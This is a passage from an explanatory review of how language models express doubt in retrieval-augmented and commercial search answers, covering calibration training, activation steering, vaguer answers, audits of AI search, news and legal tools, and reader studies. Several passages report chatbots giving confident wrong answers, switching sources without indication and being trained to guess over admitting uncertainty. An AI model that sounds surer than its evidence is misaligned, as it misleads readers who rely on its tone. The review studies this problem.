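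Asking for hedges in the prompt had almost no effect on SQuAD 2.0. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Rudner and Cohan, 2025) also found that standard prompts do little to match a model's hedges to its own uncertainty. Tao and colleagues' ten-model study found a much larger gain from a similar instruction, but it used closed-book questions and mostly different models.

The same three reader models rated the phrases for the list and scored the rewritten answers, so part of the improvement in ECE may only show that they rate phrases consistently. Their ratings followed human ratings closely on a separate set of sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.85. However, *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?* reports that language models can use uncertainty words differently from people. The reader models also had instructions to rate a firm statement that information is missing as highly confident. In a RAG system, "The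 passages do not give the date" would therefore count as a confident answer.

The correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. With agreement between samples as the signal, a correction fitted on SQuAD 2.0 cut ECE on that dataset by 59%. Corrections fitted on TruthfulQA and MMLU cut it by 57% and 31%, respectively. The MMLU correction probably did worse because agreement overstated accuracy by only 18 percentage points on MMLU, compared with 33 on both SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA. An operator can't know how overconfident a system will be on new questions without grading some of its answers to them.

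### Training a model to judge its passages

Yeh and colleagues did not test what happens when the supplied texts conflict. The training part of the NOVA study deals with that case, although it trains stated numerical confidence rather than hedges. After finding that useless passages raised confidence and contradictory ones did not lower it, Liu and colleagues wrote three rules:

- If passages contradict each other, the model should answer from parametric knowledge and state the confidence it has in that answer.
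- If some passages are irrelevant, they should change neither the answer nor the confidence.
- If no passage helps, the model should again rely on parametric knowledge.

A trained model labels each passage as highly relevant, relevant or irrelevant and checks whether the highly relevant ones agree. It then applies the rule for that case and gives an answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%.

The four models learned this from their own responses to HotpotQA questions. Each model wrote 96,000 responses, 16 for each combination of question and passages. Liu and colleagues discarded responses that misjudged a passage or did not apply the rules. For each question, they kept the remaining response with the smallest squared gap between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. After they balanced the types of passages, 1,945 examples remained per model. The selection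 rule favors responses that express doubt when the answer is wrong, but it can also select a wrong answer at 5% confidence (a squared gap of 0.0025) over a right answer at 80% (0.04).

The table compares the trained models with the same models under a plain prompt, averaged over all four.

| Passages | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three per question, noise written by Gemini | 0.405 | 0.296 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
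| Five per question, noise written by Gemini | 0.277 | 0.198 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Retrieved by BM25 | 0.464 | 0.318 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Retrieved by Contriever | 0.492 | 0.300 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Liu and colleagues report ECE improvements of 10.9% "in-domain" and 8.0% "out-of-domain". Both are percentage points, from the first two rows, and correspond to relative cuts of 27% and 29%. The out-of-domain figure comes from supplying five passages instead of three on Natural Questions and Bamboogle, two datasets already included in the in-domain figure. All the training questions came from HotpotQA, so three of the four datasets behind the in-domain figure were not used in training. ECE fell by 11.6 points on HotpotQA and by an average of 10.6 on the other three.

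The trained models also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as measured by AUROC, but the gain was uneven. With Contriever, AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at about 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

The gain depends on both training and the written passage judgments. Putting the rules in the prompt without training lowered ECE from 0.405 to 0.350, but it also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.64. Training on the same answers and confidence numbers without the judgments left ECE at 0.406.

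The rule for conflicts can make a model discard good evidence. In one example, the question is about the home planet of an alien in *The Simpsons*. One passage gives the right answer, Rigel VII, and two give invented planets. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B chose one of the invented planets with 80% confidence. After training, it identified the conflict and answered "Xenon Prime", which is in none of the passages, with 10% confidence. The low confidence is a good warning, but the model still missed the right answer in the prompt. Across all four datasets, training lowered this model's accuracy by about 5% and slightly raised the accuracy of the other three models.

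Falling back on memory is also risky when the documents are newer than the model, which is a common reason to use RAG. Because the rules require the model to trust consistent evidence, they don't protect against errors when the only relevant passage is false or when several false passages agree. Every training example with a contradictory passage also included the correct one.

The tests with BM25 and Contriever show that the training carries over to ordinary retrieval, but both retrievers searched Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues did not test legal or medical collections, long answers, or models with more than 8 billion parameters. Even after training, average ECE with ordinary retrieval was at least 0.30, above the 0.25 threshold they cite for unsatisfactory calibration.

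### Adjusting doubt inside the model

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed a model's wording without training it. They collected questions that a model answered in doubtful language and questions that it answered in assured language. For each group, they averaged the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at the last token of the question. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

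doubt direction = average activations for doubtful answers − average activations for assured answers

Adding a multiple of this direction while the model wrote made its answers sound less sure, and subtracting it made them sound surer. A direction calculated from TriviaQA also worked on NQ-Open and PopQA, two other sets of closed-book questions. The same direction therefore seems to control how much doubt the answers express, largely regardless of the subject.

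The doubt a model expresses in its wording is only loosely tied to how uncertain the model is. Ji and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty by semantic entropy, which rises when sampled answers differ in meaning. Its correlation with doubt in the wording averaged about 0.3 for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 0.60 for Llama-3.1-70B. On PopQA, the correlation was only 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B. This helps explain why hedges that models add without being asked predict errors poorly.

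Semantic entropy and doubt in the wording also predicted hallucinations better together than separately. Averaged over the three smaller models and three datasets, each measure had an AUROC of 0.67, and a classifier that used both reached 0.72. High entropy with assured wording indicated a higher risk of hallucination. Doubtful wording may have helped partly by identifying refusals, which did not count as hallucinations.

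Ji and colleagues then used the direction to correct answers that the classifier flagged. The more a model's entropy exceeded the doubt in its wording, the more of the direction they added. The table shows shares of all questions, averaged over the three datasets. A wrong answer counts as "confident" if the doubt in its wording is below a threshold, and all wrong answers were confident before the correction.

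| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

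Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% in relative terms, while right answers fell by one or two percentage points. More than half of the reduction came from questions the model no longer answered wrongly, mostly because it refused to answer. Only 13% to 20% of the remaining wrong answers sounded doubtful, so someone checking only the doubtful answers would still miss at least four in five errors.

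Part of the effect may also come from disturbing the model in any way. When Ji and colleagues added random directions of similar strength to Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of confident wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the doubt direction. The doubt direction had a much larger advantage on NQ-Open, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the doubt direction.

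### Giving a vaguer answer instead of a hedge

A model can also show doubt by giving a less specific answer. Ellinger and Groh found that shortening full dates to the year made many more of a small model's answers correct. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) extend the idea in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* to answers that have no obvious shorter form.

One system asks a model the same question 100 times and groups the answers by meaning. It starts with the most common answer and adds the most similar ones until the set covers a chosen share of the samples. GPT-4o then writes a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it. For example, when asked for the largest US city, a model might answer Los Angeles most often, then New York and Chicago. If the set includes Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago, the claim becomes "a coastal city". This is vaguer than "Los Angeles", but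 it is true of New York, the correct answer.

Jiang and colleagues decided how much of the sample to cover by grading answers to a separate set of questions and looking for a level at which errors stayed below a chosen limit. The method guarantees this limit with high probability, but only on average over new questions of the same kind, so any particular answer may still be wrong.

On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, both closed-book here, accuracy rose steadily as the claims became vaguer. When its claims were vague enough, the small Llama 3 model was right more often than GPT-4o, which answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly with ordinary, specific answers. The comparison favors the vague answers, because the grading accepted any relevant claim consistent with the reference. For example, when the question was where the performer Pepi Litman was born, "Kiev" was wrong but "a major cultural and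 historical center of Ukraine" was accepted, even though it tells little to a reader who wants the city. Jiang and colleagues found that the measured information in the answers fell steadily as accuracy rose.

They also trained Llama-3-8B on 3,770 of these rewrites to make a claim vaguer in one step. The trained model followed the requested confidence level better than the untrained one on claims from generated biographies, which they checked against Wikipedia passages. They used retrieval to check the claims, not to write the biographies.

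Vagueness has not proved to be a sign of doubt in ordinary answers, but it would become one if a RAG system used such a rewriter. Even then, an operator who searched for vague answers would only recover the sampling result the rewriter had already used.

### Misleading signals and habitual hedging

Retrieval can undermine these methods. Rewriting from agreement between samples, steering by semantic entropy and widening a claim until it covers the samples all depend on a model's answers varying when it is likely to be wrong. Soudani and colleagues found that even an irrelevant passage can make sampled answers more alike. If a model copies the wrong answer "Bonn" from an outdated page in all 20 samples, a rewriter that relies on agreement will choose wording that expresses high confidence. A correction fitted on answers from the same system would lower that confidence on average, but it would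 not distinguish this unanimous wrong answer from a unanimous correct one.

Training or steering can also make a model hedge by default, though none of these studies tests for this directly. In an earlier example, a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and hedges 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If training raises those shares to 90% and 70%, hedge coverage triples, and ECE may well improve if the model used to sound too sure.

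| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wrong answers | 6 | 18 |
| Hedged right answers | 8 | 56 |
| Share of hedged answers that are wrong | 43% | 24% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.60 |

After training, 24% of the hedged answers are wrong, only slightly above the 20% error rate for all answers. Someone who checks every hedged answer has to read 74 instead of 14. Ji and colleagues report more encouraging results for Llama-3.1-8B, where steering raised the average doubt score of wrong answers from 0.49 to 0.61 but that of right answers only from 0.17 to 0.20. Those were closed-book answers, so an operator would need to repeat the comparison with retrieved passages.

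## Search products in use and the people who read their answers

Rewriting or retraining a model's hedges requires access to the model, a set of graded answers, or both. Users of commercial search products have neither. They read the answer that the company's model, prompt and filters produce, and decide whether to believe it. Auditors have tested several of these products without internal access, and other researchers have studied how readers react to hedges.

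### Few signs of doubt in AI search

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI tools that search the live web, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers copied an excerpt from each of 200 articles from 20 publishers and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. For every excerpt they chose, an ordinary Google search listed the original article in the first three results.

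The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. Most of the tools rarely used phrases such as "it appears" or "might", or reported that they could not find the article. ChatGPT answered every query and misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but only 15 of its responses included wording that expressed doubt.

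The published figures don't show how many of those 15 responses were wrong. Even if all of them were, ChatGPT's hedge coverage would have been only 11%, and hedging would have predicted its errors with an AUROC of at most 0.56.

The paid Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than their free counterparts, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined to answer less often. Their users therefore got fewer refusals, which are the clearest warning a product can give. Copilot was the only one of the eight tools that declined more queries than it answered, although none of the 20 publishers blocked its crawler.

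A program can easily detect dead links, but they were not a reliable sign of a wrong answer either. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited a link that led to an error page, and Grok often gave a dead link even when it had identified the article correctly.

### Confident answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a larger test in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 responses from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to 30 shared questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the responses had at least one significant problem. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, found in 31% of responses, and 20% had significant accuracy problems.

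The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%. The journalists also complained of a confident tone and an inability to express uncertainty, but the report gives examples and does not count hedges. The report also cites NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which found that chatbots left 31% of its questions unanswered in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard links the change to live web search. If that is right, retrieval gave the models material to answer with, and readers lost the warning that an unanswered question had provided, though the models themselves also changed during that year.

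The journalists found Copilot's answers the shortest, while ChatGPT and Perplexity tended to write longer ones with headings and lists. Yet all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of responses. Copilot's brevity seems to have led it to omit context, since 23% of its answers left out something important, compared with about 10% for the others. The journalists gave impressions of length rather than word counts, but their findings don't suggest that the wordier assistants were less accurate.

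The question made a much bigger difference than the product. Excluding sourcing problems, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem, compared with 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

Newer products are considerably more accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions, in six languages, about BBC stories published the same day. Four answered more than 90% correctly, led by Gemini 3 Flash at 95.6%. The questions were multiple choice, so the scores don't measure how sure a chatbot sounded. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 percentage points.

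More than 70% of the errors began with retrieval. In 38.8%, the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it answered from a different source on the same subject. For example, a BBC Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, notes that chatbots gave little or no indication that they had switched sources. The 10% answer agreed with the page the chatbot found, so there was no obvious reason for it to contain hedging words.

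The researchers also added a false detail to some questions and checked whether four of the chatbots pointed it out. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% and answered 70% correctly, because its search often found the right facts anyway. A product that gives more warnings is therefore not necessarily more accurate. These totals can't show whether, within a single product, answers with a warning differed in accuracy from those without one.

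### Answer length in legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial legal research tools on more than 200 questions in spring 2024. The tools retrieve legal documents, which their makers had advertised as a way to avoid invented answers. Legal experts graded each response by hand. They called it hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, and incomplete if it refused to answer, missed the point or gave no citations.

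The word counts in the table exclude refusals. The last two columns follow from the published shares of accurate and incomplete answers.

| Product | Average words | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 350 | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Lexis+ AI | 219 | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 175 | 19% | 62% | about 19% | about 50% |

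Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw's longer answers contributed to its high hallucination rate. If Westlaw had the same risk of error per word as Lexis+ AI, 31% of its complete answers would contain a hallucination, according to the formula for answers with many claims. The actual figure was 44%, so by this estimate length accounts for a little under half of the gap between the two products.

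Length does not explain the result for Ask Practical Law AI. Its answers were the shortest, and the same calculation predicts a hallucination rate of 17%, but about half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. A lawyer who trusted it because its answers were short would have been misled. It searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, while the other two tools also search court decisions and statutes.

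Specific detail did not guarantee a correct answer either. Westlaw produced an answer saying that the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The case is real, but the court held the opposite. A reader would have to open the decision to find the error, and longer answers contain more such citations to check.

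For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without a legal database. Their prompt included the sentence "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", so GPT-4's answers don't show how much it would have hedged by default. Companies usually keep the instructions in their commercial products secret, and those instructions could include a similar sentence.

### What outside tests leave open

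Auditors choose questions to expose problems, so their error rates differ from those ordinary users encounter. CJR acknowledges that tracing an excerpt is an unusual use of a chatbot. The EBU and BBC journalists asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which gave the assistants another way to fail. The 2026 news test may have been unusually easy in one respect, because search engines index the BBC well.

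Products also change faster than researchers can publish. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution with the legal study, on the belief that it tested older versions of the products. In the BBC's part of the news research, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later. The comparison is imperfect because the first round included paid versions of some assistants and the second used only free ones.

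The causes of an error are even harder to establish, because an auditor sees the answer and its links but not the passages in the prompt, the company's instructions or the model's settings. Suzgun and colleagues got further than most by switching off web search, which cut accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%. That shows how much the chatbots depend on retrieval, but not why a particular wrong answer sounded certain. The company may have trained or prompted the model to sound certain, or the model may have retrieved a page written in confident language.

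The Tow Center's count of ChatGPT's hedges comes closest to an AUROC for hedging in a live product, but it combines hedges in right and wrong answers.

### How people respond to a hedge

Many people take such answers on trust. In BBC research that the EBU report cites, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study sometimes needed several hours to check a single response, so most readers will judge an answer largely by how it reads.

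*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases. The participants saw no retrieved passages with the phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
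| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little. But people clearly treated "I'm not sure" as a reason to reject an answer. It was also the most common expression of doubt from the chat models in the study. In *Wrong with Confidence*, 36% of hedged answers were right, so readers who reject nearly all of them would lose many correct answers. They would also accept the unhedged errors, which make up most of the errors.

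Hedges can still help readers overall. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found that when a search system's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more of their own answers right. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. The paper's abstract reports the gain in accuracy, although a later paper on hedging says the experiment found none.

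Kim (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied cues other than hedges in an experiment with 308 people. Participants relied less on incorrect responses when these came with sources or had explanations that contradicted themselves. This is the reader experiment most relevant to RAG, because a RAG product can easily show sources. Contradictions also occur in deployed products. In the EBU and BBC study, Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster in May 2025 that the current pope was Francis and that he had died on April 21. An attentive reader could catch that error without opening a link, but most wrong answers don't contain such an obvious clue.

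### The cost of a misplaced hedge

Any real product would have to decide which answers to hedge, but the experiments on hedging leave this problem out. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied it in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using a puzzle instead of question answering and no retrieval. A person describes a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 picks one from 24 similar pieces and reports what it did. The person can't see the pieces, so a description like "the pink piece" may lead the model to pick the wrong one.

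The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people in the UK, who decided whether to accept each placement or step in. Each participant saw one version of the model's messages. About 36% of the placements were right. The last column shows the result of applying the yes/no formula to the participants' decisions, with stepping in counted as a sign of error.

| What participants saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | AUROC of their decisions |
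|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.50 |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 |
| The same, with hedges on wrong placements only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.69 |
| The same, with hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.55 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.67 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right placements from wrong ones. When the researchers put hedges on about half of the wrong placements and none of the right ones, participants did about as well as those who could see the board. But no product could place hedges this way, because it would need to know which answers were wrong.

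The fourth row shows a method that a product could use. The model output a probability that each piece was the intended one, and the researchers added a hedge when those probabilities were widely spread. In this study, the probabilities were no better than chance at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones. Of the 42 placements hedged this way, 29 were wrong. That 69% error rate is barely above the 64% for all placements.

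On the 13 correct placements with a hedge, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%. This is a very small sample, and the researchers present the drop as an observation rather than a tested result. Across all correct placements, acceptance was 18 percentage points lower than with the description alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

Taken at face value, the averages imply a net loss. Of 100 placements, participants would accept about four fewer wrong ones but also seven fewer right ones. The balance would be worse for a more accurate product. If people reacted the same way to a search tool that was right 90% of the time, the hedges would lead them to reject about 17 more right answers per 100 and fewer than one more wrong answer. Users of such a tool might learn to ignore its hedges, but then the hedges would no longer help them reject wrong answers.

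The precise description worked because participants knew which piece they wanted and could compare it with the one described. Unlike the hedge, it didn't make the model sound less confident. A person who asks a search engine a question usually doesn't know the answer, so extra detail alone doesn't help them check the response. A quoted passage might, if they compare it with the claim.

Without being prompted to hedge, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 hedged on fewer than 1% of turns, though they sometimes asked a question instead. When GPT-5 worked from images of the puzzle, it asked for clarification on 22.3% of the turns where the original player had chosen wrongly and 11.1% of those where it had chosen correctly. Using these requests to predict wrong choices gives an AUROC of 0.56, about the same as unelicited hedging in closed-book tests. However, the correctness labels describe GPT-4.1's choices,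 not GPT-5's.

### Cues that work between people

One likely reason readers misjudge these answers is that they apply habits from conversation. A colleague who hesitates before naming a date is often unsure of it, and one who answers at once and in detail often knows the answer. People also use questions, corrections and acknowledgments to find and repair misunderstandings as they talk, according to research that Poelitz and colleagues review.

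Training and prompting also shape a model's style. The EBU report cites OpenAI researchers who argue that training and testing reward a model for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues cite similar work on training from human ratings, which can penalize expressions of doubt. A company may then prompt the model for concise, direct or detailed answers. These pressures apply to every response, so a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Participants in the puzzle study rated the confidence of the original messages at 85.5 out of 100, although nearly two thirds of the placements were wrong.

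Length and layout can mislead in the same way. Journalists at the German broadcaster DW described ChatGPT's long, well-structured answers as "convincing when you first read them", and found the factual errors only when they looked more closely. Other broadcasters said that the large number of links in Perplexity's answers could discourage readers from checking any of them. When a person writes a careful page with a dozen references, it usually reflects some work, but a model can produce the same page whether or not the passages support it.

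The stronger effect of "I'm not sure" over "It's not clear" also fits this explanation, since the first phrase sounds like a speaker reporting a state of mind. None of the experiments tests the explanation directly. People can also adjust how much they rely on a system when they see its results. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which a system's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did. Users of a search product rarely learn whether its answers were right, because an unhedged wrong answer gives them little reason to check it.
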